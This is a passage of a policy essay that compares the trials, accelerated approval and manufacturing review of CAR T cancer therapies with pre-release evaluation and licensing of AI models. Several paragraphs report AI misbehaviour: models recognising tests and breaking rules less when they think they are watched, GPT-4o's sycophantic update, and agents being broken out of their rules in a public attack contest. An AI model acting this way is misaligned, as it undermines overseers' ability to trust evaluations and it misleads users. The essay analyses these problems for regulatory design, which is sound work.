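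Leaving these patients out can make a treatment look better than it is, because waiting removes the sickest ones. A slower manufacturer would lose more of them before infusion and could report a higher remission rate for that reason alone. Both figures are correct, but the 82.5% is useful to a doctor who already has the cells in the hospital's freezer, while parents choosing between Kymriah and chemotherapy need the 67%, because chemotherapy can start almost at once. Even the 67% is a little high, since Novartis counted patients as enrolled only after the plant had accepted their cells, and Lu records six deaths among those who consented but failed screening.

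### What the missing comparison hides

Of the 63 patients, 55 had chemotherapy, known as bridging therapy, to hold the leukaemia back while the plant made their cells. Nobody was required to check afterwards whether the leukaemia was still there, so some patients may have been in remission before they received Kymriah. O'Leary wrote of a "lingering concern" about this, but still credited Kymriah with the remissions because chemotherapy seldom worked in these patients and its effects were brief. She added that this reasoning applied only to this trial and that future trials should check. A later leukaemia trial of Tecartus did check, and the FDA's statistical review of it counted only patients with measurable disease after bridging and set 40% as the rate the treatment had to exceed.

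Without a control group, survival is harder to judge than remission, because every patient lives for some time whether or not the treatment works. O'Leary estimated that 79% of infused patients were alive after a year, but kept the survival curves off the label because follow-up was short. Longer follow-up has since shown that many remissions ended. *CAR-T Cell Therapies in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* reports that at three years, 44% of patients had avoided relapse and other treatment failures and 63% were alive. Those are good figures for children in this position, but they don't establish how much Kymriah extended survival.

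Without a control group, it is also hard to tell whether the treatment caused some side effects. Doctors can be confident about the cause of cytokine release syndrome because it begins within days of the infusion. But leukaemia and chemotherapy also cause infections and low blood counts, so researchers cannot tell from a single-arm trial how many of these cases the CAR T cells caused.

Even so, ELIANA predicted results in ordinary practice well. The same review describes a registry of 255 patients who received Kymriah outside the trial. Of these, 85.5% had a complete remission, defined somewhat differently than in the trial, and 52% were free of relapse and other failures after a year, compared with 50% in ELIANA. The evidence in lymphoma is more mixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *CD19 CAR-T cell therapy in large B-cell lymphoma* that American patients given Yescarta in ordinary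 practice responded about as often as those in its original trial, even though 43% of them would have been too ill or otherwise ineligible to join it. But *Efficacy and Safety of CAR-T Cell Products* reports poorer early results from several European countries, and warns that some studies of ordinary practice left out patients who never received their cells.

### Kymriah and Yescarta against standard care

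Novartis and Kite later tested their products against a control group in patients whose large B-cell lymphoma had resisted its first treatment or returned within a year. Both products were licensed for use after two failed treatments, and the companies wanted to show that CAR T therapy should come after only one. The control group received standard care, which was more chemotherapy and, if that worked, a very strong dose followed by a transplant of the patient's own blood stem cells.

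The main measure was event-free survival, the time until the treatment fails or the patient dies. The hazard ratio is the rate of these events in the CAR T group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours CAR T.

*Second-line tisagenlecleucel or standard care in aggressive B-cell lymphoma* (Bishop, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) reports the Kymriah trial, BELINDA, which failed. Westin (2023) gives the long-term results of the Yescarta trial, ZUMA-7, which succeeded.

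| | BELINDA (Kymriah) | ZUMA-7 (Yescarta) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 322 | 359 |
| Bridging therapy allowed | Chemotherapy | Steroids only |
| What counted as an event | Disease stable or worse at or after the week 12 check; death at any time | Disease worse, new lymphoma treatment or death, at any time |
| Median event-free survival, CAR T v standard care | 3.0 v 3.0 months | 8.3 v 2.0 months |
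| Hazard ratio for an event | 1.07 (0.82 to 1.40) | 0.40 |
| Patients who responded, CAR T v standard care | 46.3% v 42.5% | 83% v 50% |
| Controls who later had cell therapy | 51% | 57% |
| Survival, CAR T v standard care | Too early to judge | 54.6% v 46.0% at four years |

The response rates in BELINDA show why a control group is useful. The FDA licensed Kymriah for lymphoma on the basis of a single-arm trial in which 52% of patients responded. If BELINDA had also been a single-arm trial, Novartis could have reported a 46% response rate in patients with a very aggressive disease, which many doctors would have found encouraging. But the control group did nearly as well on chemotherapy. The FDA has since made randomised trials its preferred approach for CAR T products, according to BioSpace's *CAR-T Developers Will Need Randomized Trials as FDA Eyes Tighter Approval Requirements*.

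ZUMA-7 also gives a better view of harm. Infections occurred in 45% of patients who received Yescarta, but 32% of the control group had them too, so most of them would probably have happened anyway. (Researchers stopped recording ordinary side effects once a patient changed lymphoma treatment, which more of the control group did, so the true excess may be smaller still.)

These trials can't establish whether Yescarta is the better product, because they differed in much more than the product. Half of the patients in BELINDA waited more than 52 days between giving their cells and getting them back. By week six, the lymphoma had progressed in 26% of the Kymriah group and 14% of the control group, who had received more chemotherapy by then. ZUMA-7 allowed no chemotherapy during the wait, which probably discouraged doctors from enrolling patients whose disease was moving too fast to go untreated.

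The two trials also defined an event differently. A BELINDA patient who received Kymriah late could reach the week 12 check before the cells had time to work, and Bishop and colleagues found six patients who responded to the infusion but were counted as failures. Doctors could give BELINDA's control patients a second kind of chemotherapy without this counting as an event, whereas in ZUMA-7 a control patient who started a new lymphoma treatment was counted as having an event that day. BELINDA's Kymriah group was also slightly sicker at the start, but adjusting for patients' characteristics moves the hazard ratio only to 0.95, which is still no real difference.

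Bridging chemotherapy alone can't explain BELINDA's failure. *Relapsed/Refractory Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma* points out that a third trial, of Breyanzi, also allowed it, and median event-free survival in that trial was 29.5 months with CAR T against 2.4 months in the comparison group. Wang and colleagues emphasise the delay as an explanation, and note that no randomised trial has compared the products directly.

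### Pre-release evaluation as a single-arm trial

Most pre-release evaluations of AI models also lack a control group, but the conditions that justified omitting one in the ELIANA trial mostly don't hold for AI.

ELIANA tested for a benefit, and its 52 remissions are hard to explain by anything other than the treatment. A safety evaluation mostly tests for harm, and can miss it because the testers gave the model poor tools or stopped too soon. A sloppy trial usually makes it harder for a drug company to show a benefit, but a sloppy safety test lets an AI company find less harm. The result also depends on the denominator. If a model refuses half of the dangerous tasks and the developer scores each refusal as an inability, the model will look incapable until someone gets round the refusals.

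There is no agreed equivalent for AI misuse of ELIANA's 20% benchmark. If a model gives useful help with 30% of the steps in a type of cyberattack, whether that is alarming depends on what the attacker could have done with a search engine and existing models. Doctors had decades of records on relapsed leukaemia, and its prognosis changes slowly, but the baseline for AI misuse can change in a day when a company releases a strong open-weight model.

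A regulator could still copy one part of ELIANA without waiting for better science. Novartis had to specify what result would count as failure before it treated anyone. An AI developer could agree with a regulator, before testing starts, on the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would block release. That score might be somewhat arbitrary, as ELIANA's 20% threshold was, but the company could not choose it after seeing the results.

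Another difficulty is that some users deliberately look for ways to make AI models fail. Leukaemia can escape Kymriah by losing the CD19 protein, but people don't share instructions for making that happen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%. That failure rate would be excellent for a drug, but an attacker can keep trying, then reuse and share whatever works, so the average rate is a poor measure of how safe an agent is against attackers.

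### How well AI evaluations predict use

Some researchers have compared AI models' test results with randomised trials in people and found large gaps. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out relevant details or failed to pick the right answer from several the model offered.

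The same kind of gap can make a model look more dangerous than it is. AI models had scored so well on written biology tests that many people worried about novices using them to do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. That is four or five people in each group, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The AI group also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the test scores had suggested a much larger benefit.

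Both trials used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so neither measures how useful or dangerous today's models are. They still show that a score for the model alone is a poor substitute for measuring how people perform with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise concludes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Testing before approval has been a better guide for CAR T therapy. ELIANA's remission rate held up in the registry, partly because doctors outside the trial gave nearly the same treatment to nearly the same kind of patient.

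Evaluations overstated what the models could do for users in these two trials, but they understate it when testers miss a method that users later discover. Errors in both directions are harder to handle than errors in one, which a regulator could offset with a safety margin, as engineers do.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a leukaemia cell behaves the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to tell tests from ordinary use.

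Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking. The training greatly reduced such behaviour, but the models broke rules less when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Some of the measured improvement may therefore exist only under test conditions.

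Patients' expectations affect how they say they feel, so researchers running drug trials hide who got the real drug. AI testers have a related problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They can try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real past conversations. This should help when testing everyday behaviour, but less with the most serious risks, because a realistic test of sabotage needs an opportunity for sabotage, which a capable model may recognise as a test. Until testers can rule this recognition out, a bad result deserves more weight than a good one.

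### Testing AI with real controls

Supporters of AI licensing can answer much of this well, because models are easier to test than CAR T therapies. Novartis could infuse each child only once and had to wait months for the result. An AI developer can run a test ten thousand times overnight, then change one word and run it again, without patients dying in the meantime. Because copies of a model are identical, a tester can also send the same request to the old and new models and observe both outcomes, which a doctor can't do with two treatments in one patient. The old model is therefore a true control. For average behaviour on a known set of requests, this is better evidence than any clinical trial offers.

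Developers can extend the comparison to real users through a randomised staged rollout. They give the new model to, say, 1% of users chosen at random, leave the rest on the old one, and compare complaints, errors and detected misuse before expanding the rollout. This avoids the problem of artificial tests because the requests are real.

A controlled comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after its standard evaluations looked good and a small randomised comparison suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for this behaviour. People enjoy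 flattery, so a comparison based on what users liked could easily count the fault as an improvement.

Comparing each model with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If every new version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, ten releases can add up to a large loss without any of them failing the comparison. Statisticians call this problem biocreep in drug trials that only have to show a new product is not much worse than an old one. A regulator can prevent it by comparing every new model with the same fixed model, or by adding an absolute limit.

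Staged rollouts are weakest against the harms that people most want a licence to prevent. A rollout to 1% of users may include no one who is planning a serious attack. If it does, the victims may well be among the other 99% or not users at all, in which case comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm. A regulator who relies on a staged rollout to detect a catastrophic capability would also find it only after some of the public had access to it. For these harms, the developer has to find the evidence before release, which usually means testing a single model on a set of tasks and depends on the testers having chosen the right ones.

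## Accelerated approval and the duty to confirm

A regulator that cannot get decisive evidence before a product's release can approve it provisionally and require the evidence later. American drug law does this through accelerated approval, the part of that law that most resembles a provisional licence for an AI model. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pathway to 1988, when AIDS activists protested outside the FDA to get antiviral drugs that companies were still testing. In *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, Karas describes a bargain in which patients get a promising drug sooner and the company agrees to find out whether it helps them. Kymriah and Yescarta entered the market in 2017 without accelerated approval, but several later CAR T uses relied on it.

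### What the law requires

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the FDA base accelerated approval on a surrogate endpoint or on a clinical result that patients can feel and that appears sooner than death or lasting damage. The agency must consider how severe and rare the condition is and what other treatments exist. Its regulations add that the product should offer a meaningful advantage over those treatments.

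Accelerated approval requires substantial evidence, the same standard of proof as ordinary approval, though many people think the standard is lower. The company must show convincingly that its drug shrinks tumours, for example. The FDA can then accept a reasonable prediction that patients whose tumours shrink will live longer or feel better, based on what scientists know about the disease and about similar drugs.

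The company then normally has to run a confirmatory trial. If the FDA decides not to require one, it must publish its reasons. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence, if the trial does not confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows that the product is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes the product with false claims. Before withdrawing the approval, the FDA must give notice and an explanation, offer a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. The company can also require the FDA to consult an advisory committee if none has yet considered the proposed withdrawal. The product can stay on sale during this process.

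### What changed in 2022

FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out that the FDA has been able to withdraw a drug's approval over a neglected trial since the pathway began. But this threat is weak when patients already rely on the drug. Approval can also ruin the trial, because a patient who can get the new drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial that might randomly assign them to the old treatment.

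In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over companies before approval, when they most want something from it. The agency may now refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way. By the day of approval it must set the conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the law now sets out the faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

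The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use the first of these powers. A trial counts as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a target completion date that reflects diligent work, and is progressing well enough for the FDA to expect it to finish on time. The FDA looks at how many hospitals are taking part and how quickly patients join. If it expects recruitment to fall sharply after approval, it may want every patient enrolled before approval. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak. A company can also use a single trial, with early results on the surrogate to support approval and later results on survival to confirm it.

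This document is only guidance, and the FDA still marked it as a draft in May 2026, but the agency had enforced the idea before writing it down. In March 2024 it rejected odronextamab, an antibody treatment for lymphoma, over the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. The FDA has also said it will not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

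The statute lets the FDA accept patient registries, health records or larger data sets to confirm the benefit of products it has designated as regenerative advanced therapies. If the agency agrees, the maker of a CAR T therapy with that designation may not need to run a new randomised trial.

### The CAR T uses

The FDA gave CAR T products accelerated approval for the five uses below between 2020 and 2024. Each decision relied on a single-arm trial in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment.

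| Product and disease | Approval | Trial | Patients analysed | Responded | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tecartus, mantle cell lymphoma | July 2020 | ZUMA-2 | 60 | 87% | 62% |
| Yescarta, follicular lymphoma | March 2021 | ZUMA-5 | 81 | 91% | 60% |
| Kymriah, follicular lymphoma | May 2022 | ELARA | 90 | 86% | 68% |
| Breyanzi, chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | March 2024 | TRANSCEND CLL 004 | 65 | 45% | 20% |
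| Breyanzi, follicular lymphoma | May 2024 | TRANSCEND FL | 94 | 96% | 73% |

The difference comes from the diseases rather than the strength of the effect, since most of these response rates are at least as high as the one that supported Kymriah's regular approval for childhood leukaemia. Relapsed childhood leukaemia usually kills quickly, but patients often live with follicular lymphoma for more than ten years and go through several treatments. According to the FDA, 75% of the patients who responded to Kymriah in ELARA were still in response after nine months. That is encouraging, but nine months is short for this disease, and the trial had no control group.

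The choice between accelerated and regular approval also depends on judgement. In May 2024 the FDA gave Breyanzi regular approval for mantle cell lymphoma based on a single-arm trial. Four years earlier, it had given Tecartus only accelerated approval for the same disease on similar evidence.

Kymriah and Breyanzi received accelerated approval for follicular lymphoma after Yescarta already had it, because the FDA does not usually count a drug as an available therapy while its benefit is unconfirmed. Several products can therefore hold provisional approval for the same disease, and doctors may have to choose between them without knowing whether any of them extends life.

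Tecartus completed the process in five years and eight months. The study that Kite had to conduct was itself uncontrolled. It extended ZUMA-2 to a group of patients who had not yet taken a BTK inhibitor, a standard type of drug for the disease. Such a study can show that responses last and occur in more kinds of patients, but not how much the treatment extends survival.

For follicular lymphoma, the companies planned randomised comparisons with standard treatment: ZUMA-22 for Yescarta, LEDA for Kymriah and TRANSFORM FL for Breyanzi. Kite and Novartis set up theirs only after approval, which the FDA would now generally not allow. Yescarta's approval for follicular lymphoma is still provisional after more than five years. Trials in slow-growing cancers take a long time because researchers have to wait for enough patients in both groups to get worse. Kymriah had the regenerative therapy designation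 for follicular lymphoma, so the law would also let the FDA accept registry data to confirm its benefit.

### The December 2025 article

On 8 December 2025 FDA officials, including Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then the head of its biologics centre, set out a stricter approach to CAR T products in the medical journal *JAMA*. They wrote that response rates from single-arm trials would in most cases support only accelerated approval, and that regular approval would generally need a randomised trial measuring a direct benefit such as survival. They wanted new products to beat the control treatment, which might be a CAR T therapy already on the market, not just match it.

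FDA leaders left room for single-arm trials in rare cancers and in patients who had already had several treatments, where randomisation might be unethical or impractical. A company using accelerated approval would have to justify its claim of unmet need, for example by showing better results or fewer side effects than existing therapies. AABB's *FDA Leaders Outline New Regulatory Framework for Oncologic CAR T-Cell Therapy Approvals* (2025) says that longer follow-up or data from ordinary practice might then confirm the benefit. The passage Al-Faruque quotes is stricter, because it says the FDA expected a randomised trial to follow a nonrandomised one.

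Under this approach, Kymriah's original leukaemia trial would probably have led to accelerated approval, with a further trial to follow. Weeks before the policy shift, the head of Allogene, a CAR T developer, had told investors that the single-arm route was "still wide open", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA steers cancer CAR-T developers toward randomized superiority trials in policy shift*. According to the same article, the developers of anito-cel, the myeloma treatment awaiting a decision this month, planned to file on a single-arm trial and might not get full approval with it.

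By late 2026 the CAR T article no longer stood as FDA policy. Makary resigned in May (AJMC, *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner*, 2026). In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said the article was neither policy nor guidance (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Congresswoman Diana DeGette had complained in February that the agency was announcing policy in journals, which its own regulations prohibit. The FDA replied that the announcements she asked about did not communicate its policy, she told a House hearing (DeGette, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2026).

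It is harder to tell what the agency does in practice. Diamantas made the statement in a letter that the FDA did not release, which left companies unsure what to expect, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). FDA reviewers can still ask for a randomised trial in any given case, and their reasons for wanting one predate the December 2025 article. The FDA's leadership has also kept changing. The biologics centre got a new permanent head in September (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*), and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 1 December that the agency had another acting commissioner.

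One case suggests that the FDA has become more flexible about single-arm trials. Tabelecleucel is a T-cell therapy, though not a CAR T product, for a cancer that can follow a transplant. The FDA rejected it on 9 January 2026 (Cobb, *Prasad’s rule by fiat spilled into accelerated approvals in hematology and oncology*, 2026). The agency later met the developers and accepted that a single-arm trial might be adequate if they compared its results with those of a group of past patients chosen in advance (OncLive, *Tabelecleucel BLA Is Resubmitted to FDA for EBV+ Post-Transplant Lymphoproliferative Disease*, 2026). About half of the 75 patients in the updated trial responded. The FDA has accepted the resubmitted application for review and aims to decide by 31 March 2027 (OncLive, *FDA Accepts BLA Resubmission for Tabelecleucel in EBV+ Post-Transplant Lymphoproliferative Disease*, 2026).

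The episode is a warning to designers of AI licences about standards that exist only in officials' articles. A company planned a trial under one set of expectations, read about another in a journal, and seven months later learned that the article did not count. CAR T developers can at least fall back on a statute and decades of decisions, while a new AI regulator would have neither.

### How often companies keep the promise

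The best count for cancer drugs is from Liu and colleagues (2024), who followed 46 uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46. They failed to show either for 19, and 7 had no results yet.

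Nine of the 29 conversions therefore happened without proof that patients lived longer or better. Xu and colleagues cite these nine as a sign of FDA leniency. That may be a bit harsh, since a drug that delays a cancer's growth can be worth having even if nobody has shown that it extends life. Still, conversion does not necessarily mean that a trial confirmed such a benefit, and the surrogate predicted a proven benefit in only about half the cases with results.

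According to FDA guidance, the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit in cancer is about three years and falling. This figure covers only drugs whose benefit was confirmed, so a patient who takes a newly approved drug should expect to wait longer to learn whether it works, if they ever do. Withdrawal can be slow too. The worst known example is Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 and its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023 because the company fought the withdrawal.

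The FDA still uses the pathway regularly despite these problems. In September 2026 it used it to approve a new myeloma drug, as The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026) reported.

### A rule for approving early

A simple calculation shows what the case for early approval depends on. Suppose a product has probability p of being beneficial. It does B units of good per year if it is, and otherwise H units of harm per year through side effects, cost and patients missing better treatments. A confirmatory trial takes T years, and removing a failed product from the market takes another L years. K is any harm that withdrawal cannot undo.

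If the regulator waits for the trial, a good product arrives T years late and a bad one never arrives. If it approves early, it gains BT when the product is good and loses H(T + L) + K when it is bad. Early approval is better on average when

pBT > (1 − p)(H(T + L) + K).

In this example, p = 0.8, B = 10, H = 4, T = 3 and L = 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison matters.

| Irreversible harm | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
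|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24 | 0.2 × (4 × 4 + 0) = 3.2 | Approve early |
| K = 200 | 24 | 0.2 × (4 × 4 + 200) = 43.2 | Wait |

The answer changes at K = 104. When nothing is irreversible, early approval is worthwhile even if the probability of benefit is only 35%, because the regulator can correct a mistake. At K = 200, the regulator would need to be about 88% sure of a benefit.

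The 80% is optimistic for cancer drugs. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a figure closer to 51% (20 out of 39). At that rate, the expected gain is about 15 and the expected loss without irreversible harm is about 8, so early approval is still better, but a K of 16 is now enough to reverse the decision. For CAR T therapy in a patient with no other options, B is large and much of the harm falls on someone who would otherwise die of the cancer, so the calculation often favours approval.

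The formula wrongly uses the same T on both sides. Patients lose more by waiting for a longer trial, so the formula favors approval when trials are slow. But approval can itself slow the trial down. Suppose p is 0.4 and the trial would take three years without approval. If it still takes three years after approval, the expected gain is 12 and the expected loss is 9.6, so the regulator should approve. If approval drives patients away and the trial takes six years, the gain stays at 12 but the loss rises to 16.8, so the regulator should wait. The argument for the 2022 reform is that a trial that has already enrolled its patients will take about as long with approval as without it.

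The rule also assumes that the trial will happen anyway. Xu and colleagues at Duke University drop that assumption. In their model, only the company knows what the confirmatory trial will cost. A company that expects to lose money will abandon the drug, even if it might have been a good one. The regulator can make the trial worth running by letting the company sell early to some fraction a of the market, or by promising leniency, meaning a lower bar for final approval than it would otherwise choose.

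If q is the chance of final approval, the company will pay for the trial when its cost is below

a + (λ₀ + λ₁a)q.

The first term is the profit from early sales, scaled so that selling to the whole market earns 1. The bracket is the profit after final approval, with a fixed part, λ₀, and a part that grows with early sales, λ₁a, because doctors used to a drug prescribe more of it later. Suppose λ₀ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and q = 0.5. With no early sales the company can expect to earn 1, so it won't run a trial that costs 1.5. Early access to half the market raises its expected earnings to 1.75, so it will run the trial. Full access would raise them to 2.5, which is more than the regulator needs to offer.

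Xu and colleagues find that the best policy depends on the drug's expected value and the trial's cost. If the trial is cheap enough that the company will run it regardless, the regulator should offer full early approval to a promising drug, none to an unpromising one, and no leniency to either. If the trial may be expensive, it can make sense to allow early sales of a drug with negative expected value to help pay for the evidence. In some of these cases they recommend partial approval, for instance for one group of patients. In their simulations, as a drug's prospects improve, the amount of early access first rises, then falls as likely final approval becomes a sufficient incentive, and then jumps to full access once the drug is worth selling early for its own sake.

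The Duke model has no equivalent of K. It assumes that a bad drug does harm in proportion to its sales, so the harm stops when sales stop, and that the regulator learns whether the drug works only from the trial, not from experience with patients. Both assumptions suit many medicines better than they suit AI models, which can cause irreversible harm but also produce a lot of evidence in use.

### What an AI developer would have to confirm

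Accelerated approval postpones proof of benefit, but the company must still show before approval that the product is acceptably safe for its patients. The FDA admits that small, short trials may miss rare or delayed side effects. Advocates of AI licensing want proof of safety, and few would ask developers to prove that their models are useful. A provisional AI licence would therefore postpone the proof of safety that the licence is meant to require, and the public would have to take more on trust than patients do under accelerated approval.

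The surrogate for an AI model would be a test result, which might measure how often the model completes a simulated cyberattack, how long its safeguards withstand skilled attackers, or how often it deceives its users in staged situations. Developers can measure most of these quite precisely by repeating the test, but it is harder to link the results to harm in the world. Cancer researchers can compare tumour response with survival across dozens of past trials. The equivalent for AI would be a record of many models' scores on a fixed test and the harm each model later caused. Nobody has such a record for severe harms, and in the randomised trials of medical and laboratory help, a model's scores when tested alone were a poor guide to what people did with it.

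Confirmation is feasible for common harms. Suppose an old model gives dangerous advice in 1% of medical conversations and the regulator wants to know whether the new one does so in 1.1%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a sample of about 163,000 conversations with each model, assuming a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular service can collect those in a day. Reviewing them takes longer, but a developer could finish the study in weeks, while a cancer researcher would need years to confirm a treatment's benefit.

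If confirmation takes only weeks, though, there is less reason to release the model to everyone first. With a one-month trial, immediate withdrawal and the same values of p, B and H, early approval is worthwhile only if K is below 3, compared with 104 for the three-year trial. The regulator would do better to confirm the result during a limited rollout. A limited rollout would also preserve the control group, which disappears once everybody has the new model, much as a drug trial loses its volunteers after approval.

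Observation is nearly useless for confirming that catastrophes are rare. If disasters occur at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt). Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/t. After six months without a disaster, the data alone cannot rule out a rate of six a year, and after three years they still cannot rule out one a year. To show by observation that a model causes fewer than one disaster a century, the regulator would have to watch it for 300 years.

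Near misses and smaller incidents could supply more data. Airlines learn from near-collisions, and an AI regulator could count blocked attacks or attempts by a model to evade its monitors. But those counts are surrogates too, and someone would have to show that they predict the disaster. The FDA refuses to consider accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial isn't feasible, and the same rule for AI would rule out a provisional licence for these risks. The developer would need either enough evidence of safety before release or safeguards strong enough that it matters less whether the model is dangerous.

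### When the model is gone before the proof arrives

Frontier models also have short commercial lives. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 less than three months later, in February 2026. Developers often keep older models available to businesses for a year or more, but a confirmatory study on the three-year timetable of cancer drugs would finish when hardly anyone still used the model. Even the FDA's 180-day progress reports would be too slow, because several new models could appear before the second report was due.

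A model's short life changes the approval calculation. Suppose a model will be obsolete in six months and the confirmatory study takes three years. Waiting for the study then means refusing the model. With p, B and H as before, the expected gain from releasing it is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4. Refusal becomes the better choice once the irreversible harm, K, exceeds 18, down from 104. The model has less time to do good and less time to do ordinary harm, but irreversible harm is just as large. B may also be small, because people without the new model can usually still use the previous one. Whether K is large for AI depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a release.

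In the Duke model, λ₀ and λ₁ are close to zero for a product that is obsolete when the trial ends, so the developer earns all its revenue under the provisional licence. It may well be able to afford the study, since testing costs little compared with the revenue of a leading AI company, but it has no commercial reason to finish. The threat of withdrawal gives it no incentive either once it has retired the product. Novartis and Kite, by contrast, sell the same products for a decade or more and have a lot to lose from a failed trial.

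A law could restore the incentive to complete confirmatory studies by making the company responsible for them. The regulator could refuse to license a developer's next model until the developer had delivered the study it owed on the last one, which would affect the developer within months. The company would need to keep the old model and its logs for the researchers, which is easy compared with keeping patients in a trial.

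The evidence would still arrive too late for the model it concerned, but it could show how well the pre-release test predicted what happened after release. If a developer predicts from an evaluation that 2% of attempts at a type of misuse will succeed, and the logs later show 10%, the regulator has reason to distrust that evaluation for the next model or demand a wider safety margin. Over several generations, the regulator could learn which tests predict problems after release. Cancer researchers build confidence in surrogates in a similar way, by comparing early and late results across many drugs.

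Cancer researchers have an advantage because a tumour response means roughly the same thing from one trial to the next. AI evaluations become less useful as models reach the top score, and a new model may have abilities or weaknesses that its predecessors lacked. A developer that releases four models a year gives the regulator only a dozen comparisons in three years, several of them between closely related models. That could be enough to expose a bad test of everyday behaviour, but it is too few to validate a test for a disaster that none of the models has caused.

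## Manufacturing review and what counts as the same product

A test result applies only to the product tested or to one very like it. Tablets of an ordinary drug are alike enough to meet this condition, but every CAR T dose is a separate batch, and nobody will again receive the cells used in the ELIANA trial. The FDA's licence for Kymriah therefore covers a manufacturing process and a set of limits for each dose. If Novartis follows the process and a dose falls within the limits, the agency presumes that the dose will work about as well as those in the trial. That presumption is only as reliable as the manufacturing, so FDA staff review the manufacturing as closely as the clinical results.

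The FDA noted in its 2017 briefing document for outside advisers that no manufacturer can control the mix of cells in a patient's blood. Novartis has to measure the variation in that mix, remove what it can and keep everything else constant.

### The controls on a dose

The controls begin with the vector, the modified virus that carries the receptor gene. If it contains too little working virus, too few T cells acquire the receptor, while too much gives each cell many copies of the gene, which may raise the risk of cancer. Kymriah's specification therefore limits the average number of copies per cell. Manufacturers usually measure a vector's strength on a standard line of laboratory cells, but the FDA warned that patients' T cells may take up the gene more or less readily. Novartis also tests each batch of vector twice for virus that has regained the ability to reproduce, and tests every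 dose again. When the FDA reviewed Kymriah, nobody had found such virus in any trial of this type of vector.

Manufacturers use a tracking system to maintain the chain of identity, which links each patient to their cells. Only this system can identify whose cells are in a bag of Kymriah. Laboratory tests can confirm that the bag contains Kymriah, but they can't identify the patient because every patient's cells carry the same receptor gene.

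Novartis then tests samples before it releases the dose. The table groups the main tests that Lu lists.

| Property | What Novartis checks | What the test guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Presence of the receptor gene | The wrong product |
| Purity | Share of T cells, leftover B cells, leftover beads | A cancer cell in the bag, or manufacturing residue |
| Viability | Share of cells that are alive | Dead cells, which the FDA considered a possible safety problem |
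| Dose | Number of living cells with the receptor | Too few or too many active cells |
| Potency | Response to cells that carry CD19 | A receptor that does not work |
| Contamination | Bacteria, their toxins and viral genes | Infection |

*CAR-T cell manufacturing*, a review of production methods, finds that the approved products all rely on combinations of these measurements. Some properties have no limit. Novartis, for example, records the proportions of different T-cell types in each dose but does not reject a dose because of them, since nobody had linked them to patients' outcomes.

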